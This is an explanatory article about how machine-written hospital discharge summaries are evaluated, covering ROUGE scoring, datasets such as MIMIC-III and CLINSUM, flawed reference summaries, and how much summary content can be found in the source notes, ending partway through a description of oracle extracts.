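# Evaluating machine-written hospital discharge summaries: oracle ceilings, extractive baselines and the limits of automatic scores

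## Discharge summaries and how a machine-written one is scored

A clinician writes a discharge summary at the end of a hospital stay for the clinicians who take over the patient's care. It covers why the patient came in, what the hospital found and did, and what still has to happen. Writing one takes 15 to 30 minutes, depending on how complex the case is (Stanford, 2026). Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, now write first drafts inside hospital record systems, and hospitals have to judge whether the drafts are good enough to use.

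Most people who read a discharge summary were not involved in the hospital stay. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) lists primary care physicians, clinicians in skilled nursing facilities, consulting physicians and, increasingly, patients. In interviews and focus groups for *GP perspectives on hospital discharge letters*, British family doctors asked for the diagnosis, medication, pending tests, the follow-up plan and the name of whoever is responsible for it. The American doctors in *Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* wanted to-do lists, changes in medication and the intended length of new treatments, and objected to summaries that include all the data from the stay. Much of the writer's work is therefore deciding what to leave out. The salience of a piece of information is how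 much it deserves a place in the summary.

Imperial College London warns that a missing diagnosis or an overlooked follow-up in a discharge summary can leave a gap in care just as the patient moves back into the community. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research linking better discharge letters to fewer complications after discharge. This link doesn't show that better letters prevent complications, since a well-run ward may both write better letters and give better care.

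### The parts of the document

The American federal regulation *42 CFR 482.24* requires a discharge summary to give only the outcome of the stay, where the patient went next and provisions for follow-up care. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires six components. *A retrospective analysis of discharge summaries from a tertiary care hospital* lists them as the reason for hospitalization, significant findings, procedures and treatment, the patient's condition at discharge, instructions to the patient and family, and the attending physician's signature. The British standard, PRSB's *Transfer of Care*, has 22 sections, six of them mandatory.

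Record systems can fill in much of this without a language model. PRSB, which sets standards for British care records, expects the hospital's system to supply diagnoses, procedures, medications, test results and administrative details, and the person completing the document to add the clinical summary, the plan and the requested actions. The University of California, San Francisco divides the work similarly, according to its *Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Demonstration Projects 2025*. The medication list and referrals fill in automatically, but the physician writes the narrative, the most burdensome part, by hand.

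That narrative is the brief hospital course (BHC), the section that says what happened during the stay and why. In *What's in a Summary?*, Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues (2021) measured how much condensing it takes. They collected 109,726 admissions to Columbia University's medical center in New York between 2010 and 2014, and compared each BHC with its source notes, which clinicians wrote during the stay. An average admission had 18.7 notes totaling about 11,800 tokens (roughly, words), while the average BHC had 262 tokens. The notes for a stay mentioned 265 different medical concepts on average and the BHC only 26, so the writer left out at least nine in ten. Because clinicians copy text forward from one note to the next, 23% of the source sentences were exact repeats of earlier ones.

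Besides length, another difficulty is that a single clinician often has to write up the work of a whole team, as Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. The facts are spread across admission notes, ward round entries, operation notes and test results, and about 80% of the record is free text. The writer also has to match each drug to a problem and put events in the right order. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), a study at NYU Langone Health in New York, defined a good hospital course as complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation. Completeness and concision conflict, and no rule settles how to balance them.

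### An invented patient

Suppose that a patient's whole stay produced four one-line notes:

- (N1) "Started apixaban for new atrial fibrillation."
- (N2) "Continue antibiotics for pneumonia."
- (N3) "Blood cultures sent, results pending."
- (N4) "Patient resting comfortably, no acute distress."

The discharging clinician condensed them into 14 words: "Treated for pneumonia. Started apixaban for new atrial fibrillation. Blood cultures pending at discharge." A clinician's text like this one is the reference summary when an evaluator scores a machine's draft against it.

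Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm. Blood can pool in the heart and form a clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Apixaban is an anticoagulant, a drug that makes such clots less likely. If the summary leaves out apixaban, the family doctor may not renew the prescription, and the patient loses this protection even though no one decided to stop the drug. The doctor might also recommend a painkiller such as ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely in someone taking an anticoagulant.

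A laboratory keeps blood cultures for some days to see whether bacteria grow, so the result can arrive after the patient has gone home. If it shows bacteria that the antibiotic does not kill, somebody has to call the patient quickly, but people who don't know about the test won't look for the result. Even the clinician's version falls a little short, because it does not say who will check. Family doctors in *GP perspectives on hospital discharge letters* did not regard chasing pending hospital results as their job, and spoke of patients who "go through the net". Leaving out N4, by contrast, would not harm anyone.

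A draft that left out the cultures would contain an omission, meaning clinically important information that is in the source notes but not in the summary. No note gives a result for the cultures, so a draft that called them negative would contain an unsupported statement, which researchers often call a hallucination. Drafts can also get a true event subtly wrong. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe a draft that reported a switch from one anticoagulant, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban, as if the patient were simply starting apixaban. A later doctor would not have learned that the patient had already been on an anticoagulant, or why the hospital changed it.

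### Copying sentences and rewriting them

An extractive summary consists only of sentences copied from the source notes, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new wording, as language models do. For the invented patient, an extractive program could copy N1, N2 and N3 and skip N4. The summary would include every fact that matters, but "Continue antibiotics for pneumonia" is an instruction from the middle of the stay, and a family doctor might think it still applies. An abstractive program could write "Treated for pneumonia", which is better. It could also write "Treated for sepsis", a false statement that copying from these notes could not produce.

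*Patient Information Summarization in Clinical Settings* (Keszthelyi, Gaudet-Blavignac and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 128 papers on summarizing patient information, of which 13 used extractive methods and 19 used abstractive ones. Clinicians also copy some text and rewrite some. Adams and colleagues found that 64% of the stretches of text a BHC shares with its notes were a single word and 25% were two words, a sign of heavy rewriting. The remaining 11% were very long. The longest usually came at the start, where the writer pastes in a line such as the patient's age, history and main complaint.

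Language models have made abstractive drafting the normal approach, but extractive methods are still useful for fitting very long stays into a model. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (2025) justifies its extractive approach by arguing that the longest admissions exceed even a 2-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Such admissions are rare. The average stay in the Columbia data would fill less than 1% of that window, although Adams and colleagues counted only admission, progress and consult notes. Extractive methods also give evaluators something to measure against, including the oracle extract, which a program assembles by consulting the reference to get as high a score as possible.

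### How a drafting tool turns notes into a draft

Systems commonly gather the notes, put them in date order, add written instructions (the prompt) and have a language model write the narrative. In a Dutch hospital, Mehri and colleagues tested Drafted Hospital Course, a feature from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software. The feature gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the patient's demographic data, the problem list, coded clinical events and selected types of note, each with its author and date. Laboratory results, imaging findings and vital signs reached the model only if somebody had written them into a note. The prompt told the model to concentrate on clinically relevant events and discouraged it from inferring anything that the documentation did not support. Epic does not disclose the exact wording of the prompt, so hospitals evaluating the tool cannot read its instructions.

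Carenzo and colleagues instead joined all the notes of a stay into one text. If it was too long for their model, they split it into five overlapping pieces and had the model remove repetition before drafting. An earlier Epic tool, which Small and colleagues tested on stays from December 2023, summarized each note, combined the results into daily summaries, and then identified what had changed from day to day. Because the final draft was a summary of summaries, it frequently put events in the wrong order. Newer models can take in more text at once, so they don't need to summarize in stages, and Epic has since added links from statements in the draft to the notes behind them. The MedAgentBrief system of Grolleau and colleagues starts from the admission note and the last progress note. It then goes through the remaining notes one at a time, adds important information tagged with its source,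 and finally checks for unsupported claims.

The model produces a draft for a clinician to correct. Mehri and colleagues write that in routine use at the Dutch hospital, clinicians must review and edit the text. HMH Maestro's *New AI Tools in Epic to Streamline Clinical Workflows* (2026) told staff that the new Draft Hospital Course tool writes a note from chart data "which the clinician can review and edit", wording that allows review but does not explicitly require it. An evaluator therefore has to consider both the model's draft and the version the clinician signed.

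### Scoring a draft with ROUGE

Clinicians cannot read every draft from every version of a system, so developers usually begin with an automatic score. ROUGE is a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with its reference. Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004) because human judging was slow, and estimated that one large evaluation of the period would have taken more than 3,000 hours of work. Lin checked the scores against human ratings of summaries from a general summarization contest, which did not include hospital notes.

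ROUGE-1 works on single words. A repeated word counts as shared only as many times as it occurs in both texts. The formulas are:

- Precision = shared words ÷ words in the draft
- Recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the draft has words that the reference lacks, and recall falls when the draft leaves out words that the reference has. F1 combines them and stays closer to the lower of the two, so a draft cannot get a high F1 by being very short or very long.

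ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5, because the first has three of the reference's four words in order and the second has only two.

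Suppose a model returns this draft for the invented patient: "Treated for pneumonia. Started apixaban for new atrial fibrillation." All nine words are in the reference, so precision is 9/9, or 1. The reference has 14 words, so recall is 9/14, or 0.64. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.64 ÷ 1.64, or 0.78. ROUGE-L is the same because the nine words are in the same order as in the reference, and ROUGE-2 is 0.76.

The missing words are about the blood cultures. A reader can't tell this from the score of 0.78, because any draft made of nine of the reference's 14 words would score the same.

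### What an evaluator has to find out

Someone deciding whether to use such a system has to answer four questions in order, because each answer affects how to read the next.

The cultures appear in note N3, so a better system could have included them in the summary. If they were in none of the notes, no system could have included them, and the fault would lie with the record or with the choice of notes.

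A draft's score of 0.78 starts to be informative when compared with the scores of two fair comparators, a program that copies a few sentences by a simple rule and an oracle extract.

To find what is wrong or missing in a draft, someone has to check its statements against the notes, search the notes for anything it left out, and judge which errors could hurt the patient.

A physician who opens this draft at the end of a shift sees two correct sentences that read well. The patient's safety then depends on whether the physician remembers the cultures before signing.

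## Choosing the source notes and the reference summaries

Before computing any score, an evaluator decides which notes the system may read, which part of the discharge summary it has to write, and which text serves as the reference. A poor decision on any of these can make a system score higher or lower than it should. The classic results come from two data sets, MIMIC-III and CLINSUM, which have different gaps in their notes.

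### MIMIC-III and CLINSUM

MIMIC-III is a free database of de-identified records from intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. As Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization*, only intensive-care notes, radiology reports, two kinds of heart-test report and the discharge summary are guaranteed to be included. Many notes from ordinary wards are missing. If a patient spends two days in intensive care and then six on a ward, the discharge summary covers all eight days, but the source notes may cover only the first two.

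Shing and colleagues therefore kept only stays with at least one admission note, which they took as a sign of a fuller record. This left about 6,000 stays, roughly 10% of the total. An admission note is weak evidence of a fuller record, because the later ward notes may still be missing. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), a later project by Adams with researchers at Amazon, used far more of the database, 47,553 patients, and found only 60% of the references' medical concepts in the source notes.

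CLINSUM, Adams and colleagues' Columbia dataset, covers a whole hospital but not all of its notes. On clinicians' advice, the researchers kept admission notes, daily progress notes and specialists' consult notes. They left out nursing notes, social work notes, radiology reports and structured data such as laboratory values, reasoning that most of the structured data and report findings also appear in the notes they kept.

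| | MIMIC-III (2022 project) | CLINSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 47,553, intensive care | 68,936, all kinds of stay |
| Source notes per stay | 29 | 18.7 |
| Source length per stay | 7,553 tokens | 11,839 tokens |
| Average BHC | 370 tokens | 262 tokens |
| Main gap in the notes | Ordinary wards, outpatient clinics | Nursing notes, radiology reports |
| Access | Free | Closed, to protect patients' privacy |

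Outside researchers can't rerun an experiment on CLINSUM, which is one reason so much work uses MIMIC-III despite its gaps. Adams and colleagues also dropped stays with more than 20,000 tokens of notes, fewer than one in ten, to keep the modeling feasible. The averages in the table probably describe the data before this cut, since the standard deviation of the source length, about 21,500 tokens, is too large for a set capped at 20,000. Clinicians probably want help most with long stays, so a hospital testing a drafting tool should include them in its sample.

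A newer data set changes the task more than either of these. *A dataset and benchmark for hospital course summarization* (2024) draws on MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients at the same Boston hospital. The input for each BHC is therefore the rest of the same discharge summary. A clinician has already picked out the relevant history, findings and test results, so the system has much less to select. Discharge Me!, a public competition in 2024, also used MIMIC-IV. A high score on such data is weak evidence that a system can condense the raw notes of a stay.

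### Which notes the system reads

A hospital that tests a system on its own records can choose from all its notes. Carenzo and colleagues watched resident physicians write discharge summaries to see which documents they opened. After a first round of testing, the team dropped some nursing notes and board round entries that it considered less informative, and the four residents who evaluated the drafts agreed.

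Such pruning shortens the input but can remove evidence. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, give an example in which a model's draft lists worsening septic shock as the reason a patient needed a breathing tube. The nursing notes they quote show that the real reason was a procedure.

Choosing notes by date doesn't save much reading either. Adams and colleagues counted how many notes a reader must read to find every medical concept that the BHC shares with the notes. A reader who starts with the oldest note must read 80% of the notes on average, and one who starts with the newest must read 73%. Even a reader who knew in advance which notes were the most useful would have to read half.

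Much of the text in these notes is not new. Adams and colleagues cite a study which found that, in a typical progress note, clinicians typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36% from elsewhere in the record, such as a medication list. Copying makes the source longer without adding facts, and it separates statements from their original dates. Suppose the invented patient stopped antibiotics on day five, but a doctor copied "Continue antibiotics for pneumonia" into the note for day six. A system that relies on the latest note would report that treatment continues. Deleting repeated sentences shortens the source, but someone has to decide which copy to keep. The first copy gives the right date for an event, but a later one may be the only evidence that a problem persisted.

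Chung and colleagues point out that when a clinician corrects an error in a newer note, the error remains in the older notes, where a system can still find it.

The evaluator also has to keep the reference summary out of the source notes. Hospital records often include earlier versions of the discharge summary, and a system that reads one can copy it. Carenzo and colleagues listed every type of document that resembles a discharge summary, removed them from the source notes and set them aside for the evaluation. To prevent another leak, Shing and colleagues put all of a patient's stays into the same part of the data, so that a model could not train on one stay and then be tested on the same patient's history.

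### Which section the system writes

Shing and colleagues had their systems write seven sections of the discharge summary, including the chief complaint, family history and BHC. A system can often copy the family history from the admission note, but it has to draw on the whole stay to write the BHC. An average score over all seven sections would hide poor performance on the BHC, the hardest of them.

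Scoring the BHC alone also causes a problem because some hospitals list pending tests in a separate part of the discharge summary. Leaving the blood cultures out of the BHC may be harmless there but dangerous elsewhere. Carenzo and colleagues had their system write both the clinical summary and the section for the plan and requested actions, which is closer to what the family doctor reads.

### How good the clinicians' summaries are

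Adams and colleagues call the clinician-written BHC a "silver-standard" reference, meaning it can serve as an answer key but has known faults. They cite a 2007 review by Kripalani and colleagues of studies on what discharge summaries leave out. *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents* found far fewer gaps in 90 summaries that 24 residents at McMaster University in Canada dictated in 2009.

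| Content | Missing, Kripalani and colleagues' review | Missing, McMaster residents |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic test results | 33–63% | 3% |
| Treatment or hospital course | 7–22% | 0% |
| Discharge medications | 2–40% | 6% |
| Follow-up plans | 2–43% | 3% |
| Tests pending at discharge | 65% | not reported |
| Counseling of patient or family | 90–92% | not reported |

The ranges are so wide that no general figure can replace checking the hospital's own summaries. Complete summaries can also be wrong. When the McMaster researchers compared the residents' summaries with the patients' charts, they found inaccuracies in the medication items of about one in three.

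Newer measurements still find errors in physician-written summaries. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed 100 narratives by colleagues, along with a model's drafts, without knowing which were which. They found an average of 1.82 errors per physician-written narrative, counting inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations, and rated five of the errors as capable of causing permanent harm. The model's drafts had more errors, 2.91 on average. All the stays lasted three to six days, so the study does not show how accurate physicians' summaries of longer stays are.

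How completely a discharge summary lists pending tests depends heavily on the writer's template. *Automating a Pending Labs List Into Discharge Summaries*, by Aniemeka, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a large academic medical center where the record system began inserting the list automatically. The share of summaries that listed every pending laboratory test rose from 26.9% to 90.4%, but follow-up notes were no more likely to document the results. Two reference summaries from the same hospital can therefore differ greatly in how completely they list pending tests if one was written before such a change.

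Adams and colleagues attribute the faults to poor search tools in record systems, the number of clinicians who contribute to one stay, too little training in writing summaries, and too little time. Longer summaries tend to be worse, probably because they contain more pasted text.

### When the reference is wrong, a better draft loses points

If the invented patient's clinician had forgotten to mention the blood cultures, the reference would be nine words long: "Treated for pneumonia. Started apixaban for new atrial fibrillation." A draft with the same nine words would get a ROUGE-1 F1 of 1. A draft that adds "Blood cultures pending at discharge" has 14 words, nine of them in the reference, so its precision is 0.64, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.78. The safer draft scores lower, so a developer choosing between two prompts by ROUGE would pick the one that leaves out the cultures.

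The reference can also contain information missing from the notes. In an example from *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, the clinician wrote that a patient with a cough had received Robitussin, a cough medicine, and Robitussin with codeine. Neither appears in the source passages that the researchers matched to the sentence. The clinician may well have been right, since clinicians can also draw on ward notes outside the database and on bedside conversations. A system working from the notes could match this reference only by guessing, and a model trained on many such references learns to guess.

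### Several references

One remedy is to collect more than one reference for each stay. Shing and colleagues note that any single reference is only one of many possible summaries, and suggest scoring a draft against each reference and averaging the results. With one complete reference and one that omits the cultures, the complete draft and the nine-word draft both average 0.89. This removes the unfair penalty, but the score would favor the safer draft only if most of the references mentioned the cultures. Extra references therefore help with differences of wording and emphasis, but do little about things that most clinicians forget.

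Extra references also take clinicians a long time to write. At 15 to 30 minutes per summary, two extra references for each of 100 stays would take 50 to 100 hours, and in practice longer, because a clinician who never treated the patient has to read all the notes first.

### Repaired references

Another approach is to correct the references so that they match the notes. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* linked each reference sentence in MIMIC-III to between one and five sentences in the source. A reference sentence passed if all its medical concepts appeared in the source and it scored high enough on an automatic measure of how similar its meaning was to that of the linked sentences. Of about a million sentences, 59% failed. Discarding them would have removed most of the data, so the researchers trained a model to rewrite them. Summarization models trained on the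 rewritten references were more faithful to the notes, more informative and more fluent than models trained on the originals or on a filtered set, according to both automatic metrics and human reviewers.

Repaired references are less convincing as an answer key for testing. The cough sentence becomes "When she arrived on the floor, she was on BiPAP and had a cough." The medicines are gone, although the patient had probably taken them. According to the notes, the emergency ward had taken her off BiPAP, which is breathing support through a mask, before the transfer. An automatic check that looks for matching concepts can pass a sentence like this because the word "BiPAP" appears in the notes, even though the notes contradict the sentence. The method also does not look for important facts that the clinician forgot. It adds material from the notes only to keep a sentence from becoming too short.

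### Lists of facts from the notes

The evaluator can also do without a reference summary and have clinicians list the facts that a good summary must include. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* did this for intensive-care patients in Ireland. Physicians marked the key events in each record, and none of the three models covered more than 40% of them. With this method, facts missing from the original discharge summary don't affect the result. However, the result depends on which events the physicians chose to mark, and it doesn't measure how well a draft reads.

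Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, drew up a fixed list of 72 items for newborns in intensive care, such as the duration of antibiotics, and scored summaries of 401 stays against the full chart. Clinicians' summaries scored 0.67 out of 1 for completeness, and the machine's scored 0.91. The gap probably overstates the machine's advantage, because the same language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the drafts and scored the summaries. The team had also revised its prompts over 15 rounds to reduce omissions, while the clinicians had not written their summaries with the 72 items in mind. A list for newborns would be little use on a surgical ward, so each specialty needs its own.

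Having clinicians compare every statement with the notes is the most thorough method and takes the most clinician time. For Chung and colleagues, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements from the summaries of 100 patients, and three clinicians labeled each statement. That is about two and a half minutes per label and 16 hours per patient. Labeling the statements in a summary still does not reveal what the summary omits, which is one of the main dangers.

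## How much of a discharge summary can be found in the notes

Every fact in the invented patient's discharge summary comes from one of the four notes, but real summaries usually contain facts that the source notes lack. Published estimates of how much of a summary can be found in the notes range from 19% to 82%, partly because researchers studied different records and partly because they used different criteria for counting a fact as found.

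### Counting shared medical concepts

An early estimate comes from a class project at MIT. Alsentzer and Kim (2017), in *Extractive Summarization of EHR Discharge Notes*, compared 55,177 discharge summaries in MIMIC-III with the patients' other notes. They wanted an upper bound on extractive summarization, meaning the most that a system could achieve by copying. They worked in three steps:

1. They ran cTAKES, a program that picks out medical terms in clinical text, on the discharge summary and on the other notes. It gives each term a code from the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical dictionary in which synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share a code.
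2. They dropped any concept contained in a longer one. If a text had "head ache", they kept the code for the whole term and removed the codes for "head" and "ache".
3. They calculated the share of the summary's codes that also occurred in the notes.

The result is the concept recall:

Concept recall = concepts in both the discharge summary and the notes ÷ concepts in the discharge summary

The invented patient's summary has four main concepts (pneumonia, apixaban, atrial fibrillation and blood cultures), and all four are in the notes, so concept recall is 1. If the clinician had also arranged a cardiology appointment by phone on the last day and recorded it only in the summary, four of the five concepts would be in the notes and concept recall would be 0.8.

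Across the MIMIC-III summaries, average concept recall was 0.375 when Alsentzer and Kim searched the notes from the same stay, and 0.431 when they searched the patient's whole record. The second figure may be slightly too high, because they do not mention leaving out later stays, whose notes did not yet exist when the clinician wrote the summary.

They also measured four sections separately, against the notes of the same stay:

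| Section of the discharge summary | Average concept recall |
|---|---|
| Procedures | 0.807 |
| Chief complaint | 0.720 |
| History of present illness | 0.665 |
| Discharge medication | 0.580 |

Procedures score highest, probably because an operation or a scan almost always produces its own report. All four sections are far above the overall average of 0.375, so the rest of the summary, including the BHC and the discharge instructions, must be well below it.

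### Why 0.375 is not an upper bound

An upper bound should be a figure that no extractive system can beat. Concept recall can be lower than the true limit, because a concept may seem to be missing from the notes for any of four reasons:

- Nobody wrote the fact down before the discharge summary.
- Somebody wrote it in a note that the database lacks.
- cTAKES did not recognize the term, for instance because of a misspelling.
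- The two texts used terms with different codes. A brand name such as Eliquis can have a different code from apixaban, the drug it contains.

Only the first reason limits every system at every hospital. Shing and colleagues, for example, call the missing notes in MIMIC-III a property of the database rather than of the task.

Alsentzer and Kim argued that the missing ward notes mattered little, because patients who spent longer outside intensive care did not tend to have lower concept recall. The argument is weak, because these patients may also have had more notes from intensive care, which would hide the effect of the missing ward notes. Alsentzer and Kim found higher recall for patients with more and longer notes.

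Later work suggests that the missing notes matter a good deal. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026) turned each sentence into a graph of its meaning and used a program to link matching points in the summary and the notes. In MIMIC-III, the program linked an average of 482 of the 819 points in a summary, or 59%. In records from the University of Illinois hospital, which cover more types of note, it linked 632 of 768, or 82%. The two sets of patients differ in other ways too, the program could handle only some of the stays, and the researchers did not check the links by hand.

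The choice of tool also changes the result. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* found 60% of the references' concepts in MIMIC-III notes, much more than the 37.5% from the same database. It used a different extractor and counted two terms as a match if their codes or wording were similar. A strict comparison can miss pairs like one in the paper's examples, where a patient's summary uses the abbreviation IUFD and the notes use "stillbirth". The paper looked only at the BHC, however, so the tool may not account for the whole difference.

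One of Alsentzer and Kim's own results also points to measurement error. They found the patient's sex, as stated in the summary, in the hospital's structured data only 67.5% of the time. Hospitals record the sex of nearly every patient, so the missing matches are more likely due to matching errors than to gaps in the records. Alsentzer and Kim also acknowledge that cTAKES is imperfect.

In other respects 0.375 is too high. To reach it, a system would have to copy enough sentences to include every matching concept, and a summary of normal length may not have room for them all. An oracle extract, which contains a limited number of whole sentences, gives a more realistic limit. Concept recall also counts a match regardless of what is written about the concept in the notes.

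### A shared concept is not a shared fact

Suppose the invented patient has a stomach bleed on the last day. The doctor stops apixaban and records this only in the discharge summary: "Apixaban stopped because of bleeding." Note N1 reads "Started apixaban for new atrial fibrillation." Concept recall counts "apixaban" as found because the word occurs in both texts, although the notes imply that the patient still takes the drug. A system working from these notes would report that the patient had started apixaban, and the family doctor might renew a drug that had just caused a bleed.

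Even a complete medication record can be misleading if the system does not distinguish between drugs that were ordered, drugs that were actually given and drugs the patient has stopped taking. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for a system that summarizes health records, lists this distinction as future work. It recommends that a summary show uncertainty when the record does not make clear whether a patient is still taking a drug.

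Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, avoided the problem by checking facts instead of concepts. They used a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, to split 200 MIMIC-III discharge summaries into 33,522 single facts and look for each one in the notes. They told the model to watch for negation, status, quantities and dates, and to accept a fact only if the notes supported every meaningful detail. On this test, N1 would not support "apixaban stopped".

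Only 18.8% of the facts in the physicians' summaries passed the test, compared with about 65% of the facts in summaries that two other language models wrote from the same notes. The test's strictness alone therefore does not explain the low figure. The physicians' summaries probably contained many details that the notes lacked. Dua and colleagues gave the models no laboratory results or medication orders, and the physicians' summaries averaged about 168 facts each, compared with 50 to 60 for the models' summaries.

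Limits on the models' input do not explain the result either. In 86 of the 200 stays, the notes were too long for the models, so Dua and colleagues cut the latest notes. In the other 114 stays, all the notes fitted, but the share was even lower, at 14.3%, perhaps because these stays had shorter records.

Five clinicians checked 20 of the verdicts on support and agreed with 19. A larger check suggests the estimate is somewhat too low. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from another developer, rejudged about 800 facts without seeing the first verdicts. It found support for 14% of the facts that GPT-OSS had marked as unsupported, and found no support for 10% of those marked as supported. If these rates held for the physicians' facts, the supported share would rise from 19% to about 28%.

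### Where the rest comes from

These estimates don't show where a missing fact came from, which determines whether a hospital could supply it to a system. Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, traced the sources of 24 discharge summaries from the internal medicine departments of five Japanese hospitals. They split the summaries into 772 short segments, each with one piece of medical information. A program counted a segment as found if at least half of its word pairs occurred in the inpatient records, which were mainly progress notes. A language researcher and two medical professionals judged the other 408 by hand.

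They found a source in the inpatient records for 61.3% of the segments. This figure may be slightly too high, since about one in five of the segments just under the program's threshold had no source, and nobody checked those just above it. They also counted information as sourced if a medical professional could easily infer it from the records, a much looser rule than the one Dua and colleagues used.

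For the remaining 38.7%, the team identified the most likely source:

| Source of the missing information | Share of the missing information |
|---|---|
| The patient's past clinical records | 43.3% |
| Referral letters | 18.4% |
| Other documents from the same stay, such as test results, prescriptions and nursing records | 11.4% |
| No document | 10.9% |
| Outpatient records | 6.6% |
| Emergency room records | 3.9% |

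The paper concludes that most of the content came from outside the patient records, but by its own figures 61.3% came from inside them. Its argument that fully automatic summarization is infeasible also needs qualifying, because only 10.9% of the content missing from the records, or about 4% of all the content, came from no document. Giving a system the past records and referral letters as well would raise the share with a source from 61% to about 85%.

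The 4% is unevenly spread, however. In the part of the summary that covers the stay itself, about 30% of the missing information, or roughly one-tenth of everything in that part, came from no document. This information included plans for after discharge, the patient's state on leaving, and the physician's reasons for choosing a treatment, much of which a family doctor needs.

The share of segments without a source in the inpatient records also varied widely between hospitals, from 23% at one to 60% at another. Ando and colleagues attribute this to differences between record systems. The sample was very small, at about five summaries per hospital, but the spread is a good reason for a hospital to trace some of its own summaries back to the records instead of relying on a published figure.

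In an earlier study, *Hospital Discharge Summarization Data Provenance*, Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2023) examined which notes the content comes from. Three physicians marked matching passages in 51 MIMIC-III stays. Passages matching physicians' notes made up 28% of the discharge summaries' text, and passages matching radiology reports made up 8%. Clinicians had copied laboratory and imaging results almost word for word but had heavily reworded the hospital course. The researchers chose stays with many notes, especially physicians' notes, so an average MIMIC-III stay probably has less overlap.

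### Reading the estimates together

| Study | Discharge summaries | What counted as found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dua and colleagues | 200, MIMIC-III | Every detail of a fact | 18.8% |
| Alsentzer and Kim | 55,177, MIMIC-III | The same concept code | 37.5% |
| Landes and colleagues (2026) | 3,520, MIMIC-III | A linked point in a graph of meaning | 59% |
| *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* | BHCs only, MIMIC-III | A similar code or similar wording | 60% |
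| Ando and colleagues | 24, five Japanese hospitals | Information stated in the inpatient records or easily inferred from them | 61.3% |
| Landes and colleagues (2026) | 494, University of Illinois | A linked point in a graph of meaning | 82% |

The four MIMIC-III estimates alone range from 19% to 60%, so a figure for how much of a summary is in the notes means little unless the matching rule is also given. The strict rule is more relevant to patient safety, because a summary that names the right drug with the wrong dose or status can cause harm.

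Better tools would not remove all the uncertainty, because clinicians also disagree about whether the notes support a statement. Chung and colleagues had three clinicians judge this, and agreement was 88.5% for statements from model-written summaries but only 73.3% for those from human-written ones. Agreement fell to about a third for statements from human-written summaries that at least one clinician marked "not supported".

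### When the notes lack the fact

A system can infer some things that nobody wrote down, such as kidney injury from a series of abnormal blood tests. It can't infer the date of a cardiology appointment that a clinician arranged by phone, so it either omits the appointment or invents one.

In Dua and colleagues' study, the physicians' summaries contained 27,221 facts without support in the notes, and the two models reproduced only about 2% of them. The models also wrote 3,603 and 4,340 unsupported facts of their own, of which only 26% and 15% matched anything in the physicians' summaries. The rest may be true, but a clinician would have to check each one outside the notes. The two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Med42-v2-70B, are much weaker than the best current ones. A stronger model would probably invent less, but it would have no better access to facts missing from the notes.

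One remedy is to give the system more of the patient's records. Ando and colleagues' results suggest starting with past records and referral letters, and Dua and colleagues' input lacked the laboratory results and medication orders that hospitals already hold as structured data. But old records contain old medication lists, so a system may present a drug that the patient stopped years ago as current treatment. Each added source should therefore be dated, and each drug marked as current or stopped.

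A clinician has to supply facts that appear in no document, and a drafting tool can make this easier by leaving a visible gap. Nothing in the invented patient's notes shows who will check the blood cultures, so the draft could end with "Blood cultures pending. Responsible for the result: [clinician to complete]." A draft ending with "Family doctor to follow up blood cultures" would read better but be more dangerous, because a busy physician could sign it without noticing that nobody had made that arrangement.

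## Building an oracle extract and reading its score

A system that copies sentences from the source notes will rarely match the clinician's wording exactly, even when the notes contain every fact in the reference summary, so its ROUGE score will usually be below 1. To estimate how high the score could go, an evaluator has a program build an oracle extract by choosing source sentences that score well against the reference. The extract's score is the oracle ceiling. A drafting tool in a hospital can't choose sentences this way because it has to write the summary before any reference exists.

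### The greedy algorithm

The usual method builds the extract one sentence at a time:

1. Split the notes into sentences and start with an empty extract.
2. For each remaining sentence, calculate the score that the extract would get against the reference with that sentence added.
3. Add the sentence that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and stop when no remaining sentence would raise the score.

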